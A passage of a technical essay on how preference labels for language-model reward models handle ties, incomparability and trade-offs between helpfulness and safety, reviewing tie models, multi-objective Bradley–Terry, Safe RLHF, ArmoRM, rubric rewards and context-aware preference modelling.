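| Bradley–Terry | 50% / – / 50% | 90% / – / 10% |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 82% / 13% / 5% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 69% / 23% / 8% |

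Which model is right matters to a developer who drops ties. If Davidson's is right, the labels that remain at a gap of 2.2 favour A by nine to one, and a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the gap. If Rao and Kupper's is right, the remaining labels favour A by more than fifteen to one, and the fit exaggerates the gap.

In both models, a tie is most likely when the two responses' scores are equal and becomes less likely as the scores move apart, so training on a tie always pulls the scores together. An annotator who finds A far more informative and B far safer can't express that with a tie.

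Both models can reproduce the result of the small-improvement test by representing the annotator as overlooking small differences, so that B ties with both A and A+. But neither model fits an annotator who clearly ranks A++ above A+ and A+ above A, yet can't rank any of them against B.

### Training language models on ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied the Rao–Kupper model to rewards for language models. They work out what happens if annotators follow it but have no tie button, and toss a fair coin whenever they would have called a tie. The Bradley–Terry fit then aims for

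σ(learned gap) = P(A over B) + ½ P(tie).

The learned gap is always smaller than the true gap. A true gap of 2.2 comes out as 2.0 when θ is 2 and as 1.5 when θ is 5, a value at which two-thirds of the labels for an evenly matched pair would be ties. The error never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is 0.96 when θ is 5, and it never reverses the order of a pair, because the coin tosses split the ties equally between the two answers. Forcing people to choose therefore weakens the reward signal without misranking the answers, provided that people are undecided because the scores are close, as the Rao–Kupper model assumes.

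Liu and colleagues had no human labels that included ties, which they name as their main limitation, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to find pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data where both responses were equally good. Llama marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen marked 3,553. They then used DPO to train a smaller language model on different mixtures of tied and untied pairs, once with the original forced labels and once with a loss that recognised ties. Either Llama or Qwen marked the ties, and the other judged the results. The version trained with the tie-recognising loss won more often as the share of ties in the training data increased, and it won well over half the time when every pair was a tie.

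That last result is probably weak evidence about what a model can learn from ties. DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since training began, so all scores start at zero. A tie label fits best when the two answers' scores are equal, so a model trained only on ties already fits its labels and should stay as it was. If it beats a model trained on forced labels for the same pairs, the forced labels probably made the other model worse. This is still a reason not to force a choice on such pairs.

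The team also tried to correct for the shrinkage in ordinary data without ties. With θ at 5, a very small model's accuracy in predicting held-out labels rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. With the correction, a larger model's answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to Llama and 53.7% according to Qwen. The accuracy figure makes the correction look somewhat better than it is, because the team tried three corrections and reported the best on the test set, and the uncorrected model was barely better than guessing.

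### A test with several right answers

A reward model trained without ties might still learn to give equally good answers similar scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, included 102 prompts out of 1,865 to test this. One of them is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The score for this part combines two checks:

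- Every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.
- The margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

A model that scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0 passes both checks. If it instead scores "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.4, it still ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but its scores depend far more on which colour the assistant names than on whether that colour is in the rainbow.

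The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list score between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on this part. The model with the best overall score got 81.2. Two reward models that the team trained on versions of Llama 3.1 scored 88.3 (the larger) and 76.4 (the smaller). Single-score models can therefore do fairly well at treating equal answers alike, at least for simple questions.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the assistant will keep giving varied answers. A spread of 0.4 between "red" and "green" passes easily, but training to the optimum with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of "red" against "green" by e⁴, or about 55. The test also covers only indifference, as between two colours of the rainbow, and not cases like the mole answers, where each is better than the other at something. Some later evaluations leave out the ties altogether. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes them because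 they don't fit its evaluation setting, which leaves 1,763 cases.

### A separate outcome for conflict

A model needs more than one number per answer to learn from "I can't rank these" without treating it as "these are equal". Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose a multi-objective Bradley–Terry model in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. They developed it for comparisons between stretches of an agent's behaviour, but it works the same way for two answers.

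The annotator can respond that A is better, that B is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable. The response is based on a list of utilities for each answer, one per aspect. Let δ be A's list minus B's. If A's utility is 3 higher than B's on helpfulness and 2 lower on safety, δ is (3, −2).

Drago and colleagues require any suitable model to meet certain conditions in extreme cases. If A is far ahead on every aspect by the same amount, "A is better" must be the most likely response, and likewise for B. If the answers are level on every aspect, the most likely response must be "equal". If each answer is far ahead on at least one aspect, by the same amount, it must be "incomparable".

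Their own model gives each response a score:

score(A better) = (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

score(B better) = −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

score(equal) = α

score(incomparable) = γ × √d × SD(δ) + β.

In these scores, d is the number of aspects and SD(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when A's lead varies a lot from one aspect to another. The constants α and β represent the annotator's general readiness to answer "equal" and "incomparable" respectively, and γ represents sensitivity to conflict. The probability of each response is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all four responses.

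With two aspects and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, a δ of (2, −2) has a standard deviation of 2, so "incomparable" scores √2 × 2, or about 2.83. "Equal" scores 1 and the two preferences each score 0. Raising e to these scores gives 16.9, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.9 divided by the total, or 78%. If δ is (0, 0), "incomparable" scores 0 and "equal" becomes the most likely response, at 48%. The last column below shows what an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts from the summed utilities.

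| δ | A better | B better | Equal | Incomparable | Ordinary model: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% | 50% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% | 50% |
| (3, −2) | 4% | 2% | 7% | 87% | 73% |
| (2, 2) | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% | 98% |
| (4, 0) | 27% | under 1% | 10% | 62% | 98% |

The ordinary model can't distinguish the first two rows. The new model can also represent the annotator whose judgments the tie models couldn't. Suppose A goes through three versions, each scoring 2 points higher than the last on both aspects, and they differ from B by (8, −12), (10, −10) and (12, −8). Under the new model, "incomparable" is almost certain when any of these versions is compared with B, but each version is likely to be preferred to the one before it.

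The last row of the table shows a flaw. A is 4 points ahead on one aspect and level on the other, so the aspects don't conflict, yet the most likely response is "incomparable". The standard deviation measures how much A's leads differ in size, not whether they point in opposite directions. Drago and colleagues show that with two aspects the problem disappears if γ is below about 0.71. With γ at 0.5, "A is better" is the most likely response to a difference of (4, 0), at 51%, and "incomparable" is still the most likely response to (2, −2), though only at 47%. With three aspects γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61, and with four or more no value meets all the requirements.

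With a single aspect, the standard deviation is always zero. If β is also set so low that nobody answers "incomparable", the model becomes Davidson's, and removing the "equal" option then gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

A convex loss curves upwards everywhere, so training that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score gap. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more aspects, no model meeting their requirements has a loss that is convex in δ for all four responses.

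The proof follows a line on which the aspects conflict, such as δ = (x, −x), and assumes that every loss is convex.

1. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" must be the likeliest of four responses, so its probability there is above one quarter. Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, levels off at both ends. A convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability p everywhere on the line.
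2. In the middle, where x is zero, "equal" must be likelier than p, so p is below one half.
3. At the ends, "equal" must be less likely than p. If its probability levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would mean that it never falls on the way to that end. It would then be below p in the middle too, contradicting step 2. So it must shrink to zero at both ends.
4. That leaves 1 − p at each end for the two preferences. Each must be less likely than p, so each is likelier than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. By the argument of step 1, their probabilities are also constant along the line.
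5. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equal" therefore has probability zero everywhere, including the middle, where it is supposed to be the likeliest response.

Some loss must therefore be non-convex. In Drago and colleagues' model, only the "incomparable" labels cause this. If training stops at a point that is only a local minimum, their error bound includes a term that is proportional to how common those labels are and does not shrink with more data. They describe a way to find the global minimum for two aspects, but not for three.

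The result probably matters less for language models than for the simple models the paper analyses. Developers already train neural-network reward models whose loss is not convex in the network's weights, even with ordinary labels.

### What the four responses can reveal

Drago and colleagues also ask what unlimited labels would reveal about the utilities, assuming that each utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the compared pairs are varied enough. The labels determine each answer's total utility, but they determine the separate aspects less well. With two aspects, swapping them changes none of the probabilities, so a developer would have to identify the safety aspect from the answers that score highly on it. The size of the conflict is also uncertain, since (2, −2) with γ at 1 gives the same predictions as (4, −4) with γ at 0.5.

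With three aspects, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well. A difference of (2, −2, 0) has the same sum and standard deviation as one of about (1.15, 1.15, −2.31), so the model can't distinguish an answer that wins on one aspect and loses on another from one that wins on two and loses on the third. This wouldn't affect an assistant trained to maximise the total. For other weightings, Drago and colleagues can guarantee that an assistant trained on the recovered utilities strikes a reasonable compromise between the true ones if there are two aspects, and approximately so if there are three. They have no useful guarantee for more than three. The developer must also know the number of aspects in advance.

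When an annotator does choose in this model, the odds of A against B are e^(sum of δ), as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model on summed utilities. A developer who dropped every "equal" and "incomparable" label would therefore recover the same total. The extra labels show where the aspects conflict, which could help an assistant decide when to ask the user a question or offer both kinds of answer, but they don't change how the two answers rank. Someone who thinks, like Raz, that no correct exchange rate exists between frankness and caution would deny that any such total exists.

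All these results are theoretical. Drago and colleagues illustrate them in a small toy grid world but report no test on labels from people. Nobody yet knows, therefore, whether annotators' "incomparable" responses follow the standard deviation of any quantity.

### Objections to recording indecision

Annotators paid by the pair have a reason to press whichever button ends the task soonest, and "cannot rank" is easy to justify. If that button is removed, they can still avoid reading two long answers by picking one at random, and the developer will count it as a preference. If annotators do this for one pair in five, a pair that careful readers would split 90% to 10% will instead split 82% to 18%, and the learned reward gap will fall from 2.2 to 1.5. Christiano and colleagues expected some random responses even with the extra options, and assumed a 10% chance that any response was random.

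Some evidence also suggests that people decline to choose for better reasons than laziness. Drago and colleagues cite two studies of when people put off decisions. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people do so more often when the options conflict, and Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that they do so more often when the options are similarly attractive. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects, who had a financial reason to answer carefully, declined to rank only about 3% of pairs. A developer could check for shirking by including some pairs in which one answer is plainly better.

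The more serious objection is that "cannot rank" mixes ignorance with conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge both sources but model only conflict. If annotators choose "cannot rank" because they don't know how dangerous a darkened mole is, the model will count this as a conflict of values, even though a dermatologist would find the choice easy. The constant β can account for ignorance that is equally common across topics, but annotators will know less about medicine than about recipes. Ignorance need not be the main cause of indecision, since Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that their subjects' indecision came more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs. But they used simple gambles, and annotators may know far less about moles. It would help to ask annotators whether more information would settle the matter, although they may not know.

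A reward model might also learn very little from undecided labels, though Christiano and colleagues disagree, at least about ties. In their experiments where a program answered in place of a person, both clips often earned no reward, and they remark that such ties still provide significant information as long as they are not too common. Drago and colleagues report that Jinghong Chen and others (2025) extended DPO with both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, and could then include tied pairs without the drop in performance that these cause in ordinary DPO. This shows that ties need not harm performance, but not that they improve it.

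How much a tie option helps depends on how annotators choose when they can't call a tie. When two answers have nearly equal scores in Davidson's model and ν is 1, a third of responses are ties. If annotators who would have called a tie choose at random when forced to pick, a developer needs about 150 forced labels to estimate the gap in scores as precisely as with 100 labels that allow ties. But if those annotators lean slightly towards one answer, and choose A as often as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts, about 67 forced labels are enough, and the tie option wastes information. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators choose at random. Researchers could test that assumption by giving the same pairs to two groups, only one of which can call a tie, and checking whether the forced group consistently favours one answer in pairs that the other group calls equal.

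## Whether judgments in one respect can be combined into an overall ranking

If annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately, and judge both well, the developer knows that A, the blunt answer about the mole, is more helpful and that B, the cautious one, is safer. Training still needs a single target, so the developer has to combine the two judgments. If preference labels are pro tanto judgments, any overall ranking has to come from combining them.

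### Adding up the scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

overall score = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety.

The weights fix how much one rating counts against another. If w₂ is twice w₁, one point of safety is worth two points of helpfulness for every prompt and every pair of answers. Developers usually choose the weights, often by trying several. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on NVIDIA's five HelpSteer2 ratings, which range from helpfulness to verbosity. They tried weights from −1 to 1 for each rating, in steps of 0.1, to find the combination that scored highest on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one answer counts as better. The model scored 92.4 out of 100. The people who decided which answers counted as better on RewardBench therefore also set the trade-off between, say, correctness and brevity.

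Weighting two aspects equally doesn't make them equally important if their scores come from pairwise labels. The gap between two answers' Bradley–Terry scores reflects how often annotators chose one over the other, so gaps are larger on whichever aspect annotators judge more consistently. If annotators pick answer A as more helpful 95% of the time and answer B as safer 75% of the time, the gaps are about 2.9 for helpfulness and 1.1 for safety. A wins the equally weighted sum even though nobody said that helpfulness matters more.

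A deeper problem is that the right exchange rate may differ between prompts. Take two requests, one for help removing limescale from a kettle and one for instructions for making a poisonous gas, with these invented scores:

| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limescale | Detailed steps | 8 | 8 |
| Limescale | Vague advice | 4 | 9 |
| Poisonous gas | Full instructions | 9 | 4 |
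| Poisonous gas | Refusal | 1 | 5 |

Let w₁ be the weight on helpfulness and w₂ the weight on safety. The detailed steps should rank above the vague advice, so four points of helpfulness must outweigh one of safety (4w₁ > w₂). The refusal should rank above the full instructions, so one point of safety must outweigh eight of helpfulness (w₂ > 8w₁). Together these require 4w₁ > 8w₁, which is impossible if the weights are positive. The developer can get both rankings right by rejecting every answer that scores below 5 on safety and ranking the rest by helpfulness.

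### The additive fallacy

The philosopher Shelly Kagan made a more general objection in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), which criticises a common way of arguing in ethics. To find out whether killing is worse than letting die, philosophers compare two cases that are otherwise alike. In a pair by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another watches his cousin drown for the same reason. If the two seem equally bad, the argument goes, then the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself.

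Kagan pointed out that adding up considerations assumes each one contributes the same amount in every case. A consideration might instead multiply or cancel the effect of another. For example, the difference between killing someone and letting them die may matter a great deal when the victim is innocent, but not when the victim is an attacker and the person is acting in self-defense.

Whether helpfulness makes a response better or worse seems to depend on the request. Clearer instructions make an answer about descaling a kettle better but an answer about making poisonous gas worse. If helpfulness does depend on the request in this way, its weight in an overall ranking would have to change sign, not just size.

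A defender of adding scores can reply that these scores measured the wrong things. An answer should get credit for the good it does, and clear instructions for making poisonous gas do very little good. If annotators gave those instructions a 0 for benefit and a very low score for safety, a weighted sum would rank the refusal first. Philosophers argue similarly that a consideration whose weight seems to change from case to case was never fully described.

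This reply may well preserve the formula, but to score benefit, annotators must now consider who is asking and what might go wrong. That is much of what a separate helpfulness label was supposed to let them ignore. The weighing then happens when they score the aspect rather than when the scores are added.

Another reply is that sums work well in practice. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reviewed studies in which simple sums, even with equal weights, predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than experts' overall judgments did. He argued that people know which factors to look for but are poor at combining them consistently. But his argument assumes that each factor counts in the same direction whatever the others are. This is plausible for an answer's correctness, but not for its helpfulness when the user is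 making poisonous gas. There is also no outcome like a student's grades that would show whether the sum or the annotator was right about the mole.

### Minimums and limits

Meta used a form of safety minimum for Llama 2. It trained one reward model on safety and another on helpfulness, each giving a score between 0 and 1. In the last stage of training, it scored each answer with only one of them:

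- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as potentially unsafe or the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

The rule handles both requests in the table, provided that Meta tags the one about poisonous gas. But it scores each answer on either safety or helpfulness, without weighing one against the other. If Meta tags the question about the mole, B wins on safety alone. If not, A wins on helpfulness alone, as long as both answers score above 0.15 on safety.

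Meta set this trade-off by choosing the tags and the threshold. On its test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. Meta had already settled part of the trade-off when it prepared the labels. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on the model, reports that the team left out every safety comparison in which an annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because they believed that people would prefer the safer answer. If an annotator had weighed safety against helpfulness and chosen an unsafe answer because it was more helpful, that choice therefore had no influence on the result.

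Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the switch with a limit. They trained a reward model R on helpfulness labels and a cost model C on labels for which answer was more harmful. The pairwise labels alone could not provide a limit, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. Annotators therefore also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and the team added two terms to the usual loss:

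loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful)).

Here s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The added terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Annotators called an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

Ideally, the assistant would get the highest possible reward without ever giving an answer with a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

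maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0,

where d lets developers make the limit stricter. During training, the assistant maximises R − λC. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Annotators thus decide where safety begins, developers decide how strict the average must be, and the exchange rate λ follows from both.

A limit on the average cost is much weaker than a minimum standard for each answer. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies the limit when d is zero. Also, once λ settles, the target is a weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt. It can get both requests in the table right only if the cost model gives the two answers about gas a much larger difference in cost than the two about limescale.

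Annotators marked 53.08% of the original model's test answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training, and they found the final model more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable λ in GPT-4's evaluations. If training reached the true optimum, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should do just as well. The advantage may therefore come from finding a good weight automatically, or from changing it as the model improves.

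Later work has tried to enforce the limit more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including one that requires the limit to hold with high probability and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Constraining the whole distribution could prevent nine harmless answers from offsetting one very harmful one.

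### Penalising a low score on any aspect

Instead of a strict minimum, developers can make each lost point more expensive as a score gets worse. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took this idea from the Inada conditions in economics, under which the first slice of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and the hundredth almost nothing. They transform a score s before adding it to the others. In the version they chose,

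T(s) = ln(s − τ + 1) if s is above τ

T(s) = β(s − τ) if s is at or below τ.

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, and β sets the penalty for falling short of it. With τ at 5, dropping from 9 to 8 on safety in the limescale example subtracts only 0.22 points, so the detailed steps easily rank higher. Dropping from 5 to 4 in the poisonous gas example subtracts β points, so the refusal ranks higher if β is above 8.

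The designers set this trade-off. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried a few values of β and τ and chose β = 2 and τ = 0, which gave the best average of helpfulness and harmlessness as judged by a language model. They transformed only the harmlessness score. In tests with a two-billion-parameter model, the judge rated 55% of the harmlessness comparisons as ties. It preferred the answers from the model trained on the transformed score in 75% of the rest. The win rate on helpfulness was only 52%.

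It's unclear how much of the gain came from the curve. With only the steeper penalty below the threshold and no logarithm, the win rates were 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, which is almost the same on average. The comparison model added the two scores with equal weights, so some of the improvement might also have come from giving harmlessness more weight.

The threshold is also a problem because the team trained their reward models only on Anthropic's pairwise labels. These labels leave the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so zero can't mark where acceptable answers begin. Safe RLHF solves this by using labels that classify answers as safe or unsafe.

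The transformed sum is still additive, so Kagan's objection still applies to it. The value of a safety point now depends on how safe the answer already is, but not on how helpful the answer is or what the user asked for. The sum solves the example in the table because the safety scores happen to be lower for the dangerous request.

### Weights that vary with the prompt

The obvious way to meet that objection is to let the weights depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do this with a reward model called ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They consider fixed weights "too rigid" because safety should matter a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer, but hardly at all when a student wants help with mathematics.

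ArmoRM first predicts an answer's ratings on 19 aspects, which it learns from eight datasets. A small neural network then reads the prompt and produces a weight for each aspect:

overall score = g₁(x) × r₁ + g₂(x) × r₂ + … + g₁₉(x) × r₁₉.

The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The network could give safety less than four times the weight of helpfulness for the table's limescale request and more than eight times the weight for the poisonous gas request.

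ArmoRM learned its weights for combining aspect ratings from ten datasets of ordinary pairwise choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The people or models who made those choices therefore determined how the aspects trade off against each other. Aspect ratings can't replace overall verdicts here, because ArmoRM needs overall verdicts to learn how to combine the ratings. If the pairwise choices were answers to narrower questions, the weights will reflect a mixture of those questions.

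Most of the ratings rose with an answer's length, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one until the correlation disappeared. This part of the trade-off didn't come from the choices, and it treats the whole connection between length and quality as a bias, although part of it may be genuine.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model it was built on. The improvement was largest for difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), while the score for easy chat questions fell slightly. This is only indirect evidence that varying the weights helps, since ArmoRM also learned from ratings that the Bradley–Terry model lacked, and the paper doesn't compare it with a version that uses fixed weights.

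The weights also depend only on the prompt, so for a given question about a mole, a point of safety counts the same whether it separates a dangerous answer from an acceptable one or a very safe answer from a slightly safer one. A transformed score could account for that difference, and developers can use both methods together.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly trained assistants with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. For example, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the highest number possible.

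A rubric for the mole example might give 6 points for urging the user to see a doctor soon and 4 for explaining the possible causes, and subtract 8 for telling them not to worry. A would then score 0.4 and B 0.6, and an answer that did both would score 1. The score is still a weighted sum, but the criteria and weights are specific to one prompt, so it fits the reply to Kagan that considerations add up once somebody describes them fully enough. The rubric's author sets the trade-off, and anyone who reads the rubric can see it.

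Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists as a training reward. Language models wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where c is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 otherwise. In another version, a language model read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. The best results on HealthBench were up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than with a judge that had no rubric. HealthBench uses rubrics too, so it may favour models trained this way.

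The version that let the judge weigh the considerations did best. This suggests that a good list of considerations helps, but a formula for combining them can lose something even when the list was written for a single prompt.

### Stating the context of a judgment

Whether A or B is better may depend on facts that neither the prompt nor the rubric contains. A might be better for a nurse, and B for a frightened person who tends to put off appointments. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose stating such facts. They use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if it is supposed to hold in all circumstances. They argue that most preference labels are non-basic, because some further fact about the user could reverse them.

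They split the task into working out the context and judging the answers within it, and show how the errors from each step add up. Let D(c) be the true gap in value between two answers in the actual context c. Let M(c) be the gap that the model would predict in that context, and M(g) the gap it predicts in the context g that it guessed. Then

|D(c) − M(g)| ≤ |D(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(g)|.

The first term on the right is the error in judging within the correct context, and the second is the error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose the user is a nurse, for whom A is better by 2. Given this context, the model would predict that A is better by 1.5, but it misclassifies her as a worried layperson and predicts that B is better by 1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from poor judgment and 2.5 from the wrong context.

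The inequality follows from adding and subtracting M(c), so it holds whether or not splitting the task reduces the error. Pitis and colleagues point out that if the model uses no context, all the error comes from judging. At the other extreme, if the context is as specific as "the preferred response is A", judging is trivial, but guessing the context is as hard as finding the best answer. They suspect that there is a useful middle ground, where one piece of context settles many comparisons.

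A more general version of the bound covers uncertainty about the context. It defines an answer's overall value as its average value across contexts, weighted by the probability of each context. This is another weighted sum, and it assumes that values in different contexts share one scale. Evidence about users could in principle determine these probabilities, but it couldn't determine the weight on frankness. Once the contexts are explicit, developers can also choose how to combine them rather than getting the Borda count by default.

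To test whether models use context, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer covering nutrition and history is better if the student is taking a nutrition class, and the one covering economics is better if the student is entering a business competition. In a check on 100 examples of each type, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

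The table shows how often several models chose correctly when the context was a short criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", or a description of the user's situation. Without any context, they chose correctly about half the time, as the design guarantees.

| Model | With a criterion | With a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same model after training on these data | 98.5% | 96.2% |
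| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Models could also ignore the context almost completely. When Pitis and colleagues told a small Llama 3 model in the context that worse answers should get higher ratings, it still favoured the answer that would normally be better in 86.5% of pairs from one dataset. Their own model did so less often, but still in 29.3% of pairs.

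The most informative test used 1,000 choices people had made on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI answers. The team's model predicted 77.2% of the choices without context, and only 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had preferred, the model predicted 90.9%. This suggests that guessing the context is harder than using it, although the 90.9% is probably too high, because GPT-4 could simply describe the winning answer in the context it wrote.

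A user's past choices can reveal part of the context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test pairs as each user would. Their model matched 52.8% of these labels without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the original profile. Invented users are probably more consistent than real ones, so a developer would likely need more choices from each real user.

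### Aspect ratings and overall choices on the same answers

None of these results shows whether developers should collect aspect ratings or overall choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the NVIDIA team compared the two kinds of label on the same prompts and answers. After rating each answer on the five aspects, the annotators chose the better answer, said how much better it was and explained why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers.

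The researchers trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model on the different labels. To give stronger preferences more weight, they multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair by 1, 2 or 3.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Five aspect ratings, combined with weights | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Overall choice only | 91.5 |
| Overall choice with its strength | 92.7 |
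| Helpfulness rating, then overall choice with its strength | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them. Chance alone could shift scores on a benchmark this size by about half a point, so the first, second and fourth rows are hard to tell apart. The team chose the five-aspect model's weights using the benchmark itself, which gave that model an advantage, yet it did no better than helpfulness alone.

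One explanation is that the helpfulness rating was already close to an overall verdict. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the annotators' overall preference. But when both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may be why training on both kinds of label worked best.

The comparison leaves out the hardest conflicts between aspects. NVIDIA had removed unsafe content from the data, so annotators never had to weigh helpfulness against safety. The researchers also discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or on average preferred neither response, and these probably included many of the pairs where aspects conflicted. The same people gave the ratings before making their overall choices, so the ratings may have influenced those choices.

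### Separate labels or overall ones

The main advantage of separate labels is that developers can see the trade-off and change it. When OpenAI reversed InstructGPT's priorities for the final evaluations, separate labels would have let it change the weight given to each label and retrain without collecting new ones.

Separate labels also avoid mixing answers to different questions in one score, but only if they record how large the differences are. In the cleaning products example, rating each aspect from 0 to 10 would show that the partial answer is a good compromise, but ranking the answers on each aspect would not.

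Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of safety labels, but only 61.7% of labels that combined both. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the combined ones. This suggests that the separate questions were clearer. But people may agree more on narrow questions just because they don't have to weigh one aspect against another, in which case the disagreement has moved to the choice of weights. Coyne adds that agreement between annotators is a sensible test when they are all trying to apply the same standard, but not when they are meant to represent a population with different views. If developers asked a representative group one of his suggested questions, how much helpfulness should count against harmlessness, they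 should expect disagreement.

Meta's test results only weakly support its case for separate helpfulness and safety reward models. Meta argued that the tension between the two aims could confuse a single model. On its safety test, the safety model was right in 64.5% of pairs and the helpfulness model in 62.8%. The gap was larger on the helpfulness test, where the safety model was right in 56.2% of pairs and the helpfulness model in 63.2%. But Meta had also trained the helpfulness model on safety labels, and it did nearly as well as the safety model on safety, so these results don't show that a single model trained on all the labels would have failed.

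The argument for overall labels is that people can consider things that no set of weights includes. NVIDIA's annotators explained their choices in writing, and a language model classified 78% of the explanations as discussing helpfulness, 61% correctness and 30% coherence. Many of the choices therefore drew on more than one aspect. ArmoRM and the better version of the rubric rewards also relied on an overall judgment by a person or a model.

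Even when annotators give a single overall label, the developer can still decide how they trade off the criteria. NVIDIA told its annotators to rank answers by how well they followed instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity, and to follow the higher priority when two conflicted. This rule is stricter than most weighted sums. An annotator who thought a small factual error mattered more than a slightly missed instruction was still supposed to choose the answer with the error.

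Collecting both overall labels and aspect ratings for the same answers seems best where developers can afford it, because they can then test the formula for combining aspects against the overall labels. A developer could look for pairs of answers that have the same differences in helpfulness and safety but respond to different prompts. Suppose annotators are free to weigh the aspects themselves, and they reliably favour the more helpful answer for one prompt and the safer answer for the other. No fixed weights can reproduce those judgments, though weights that vary with the prompt might. If those fail too, the annotators are probably considering something that the aspect ratings leave out.

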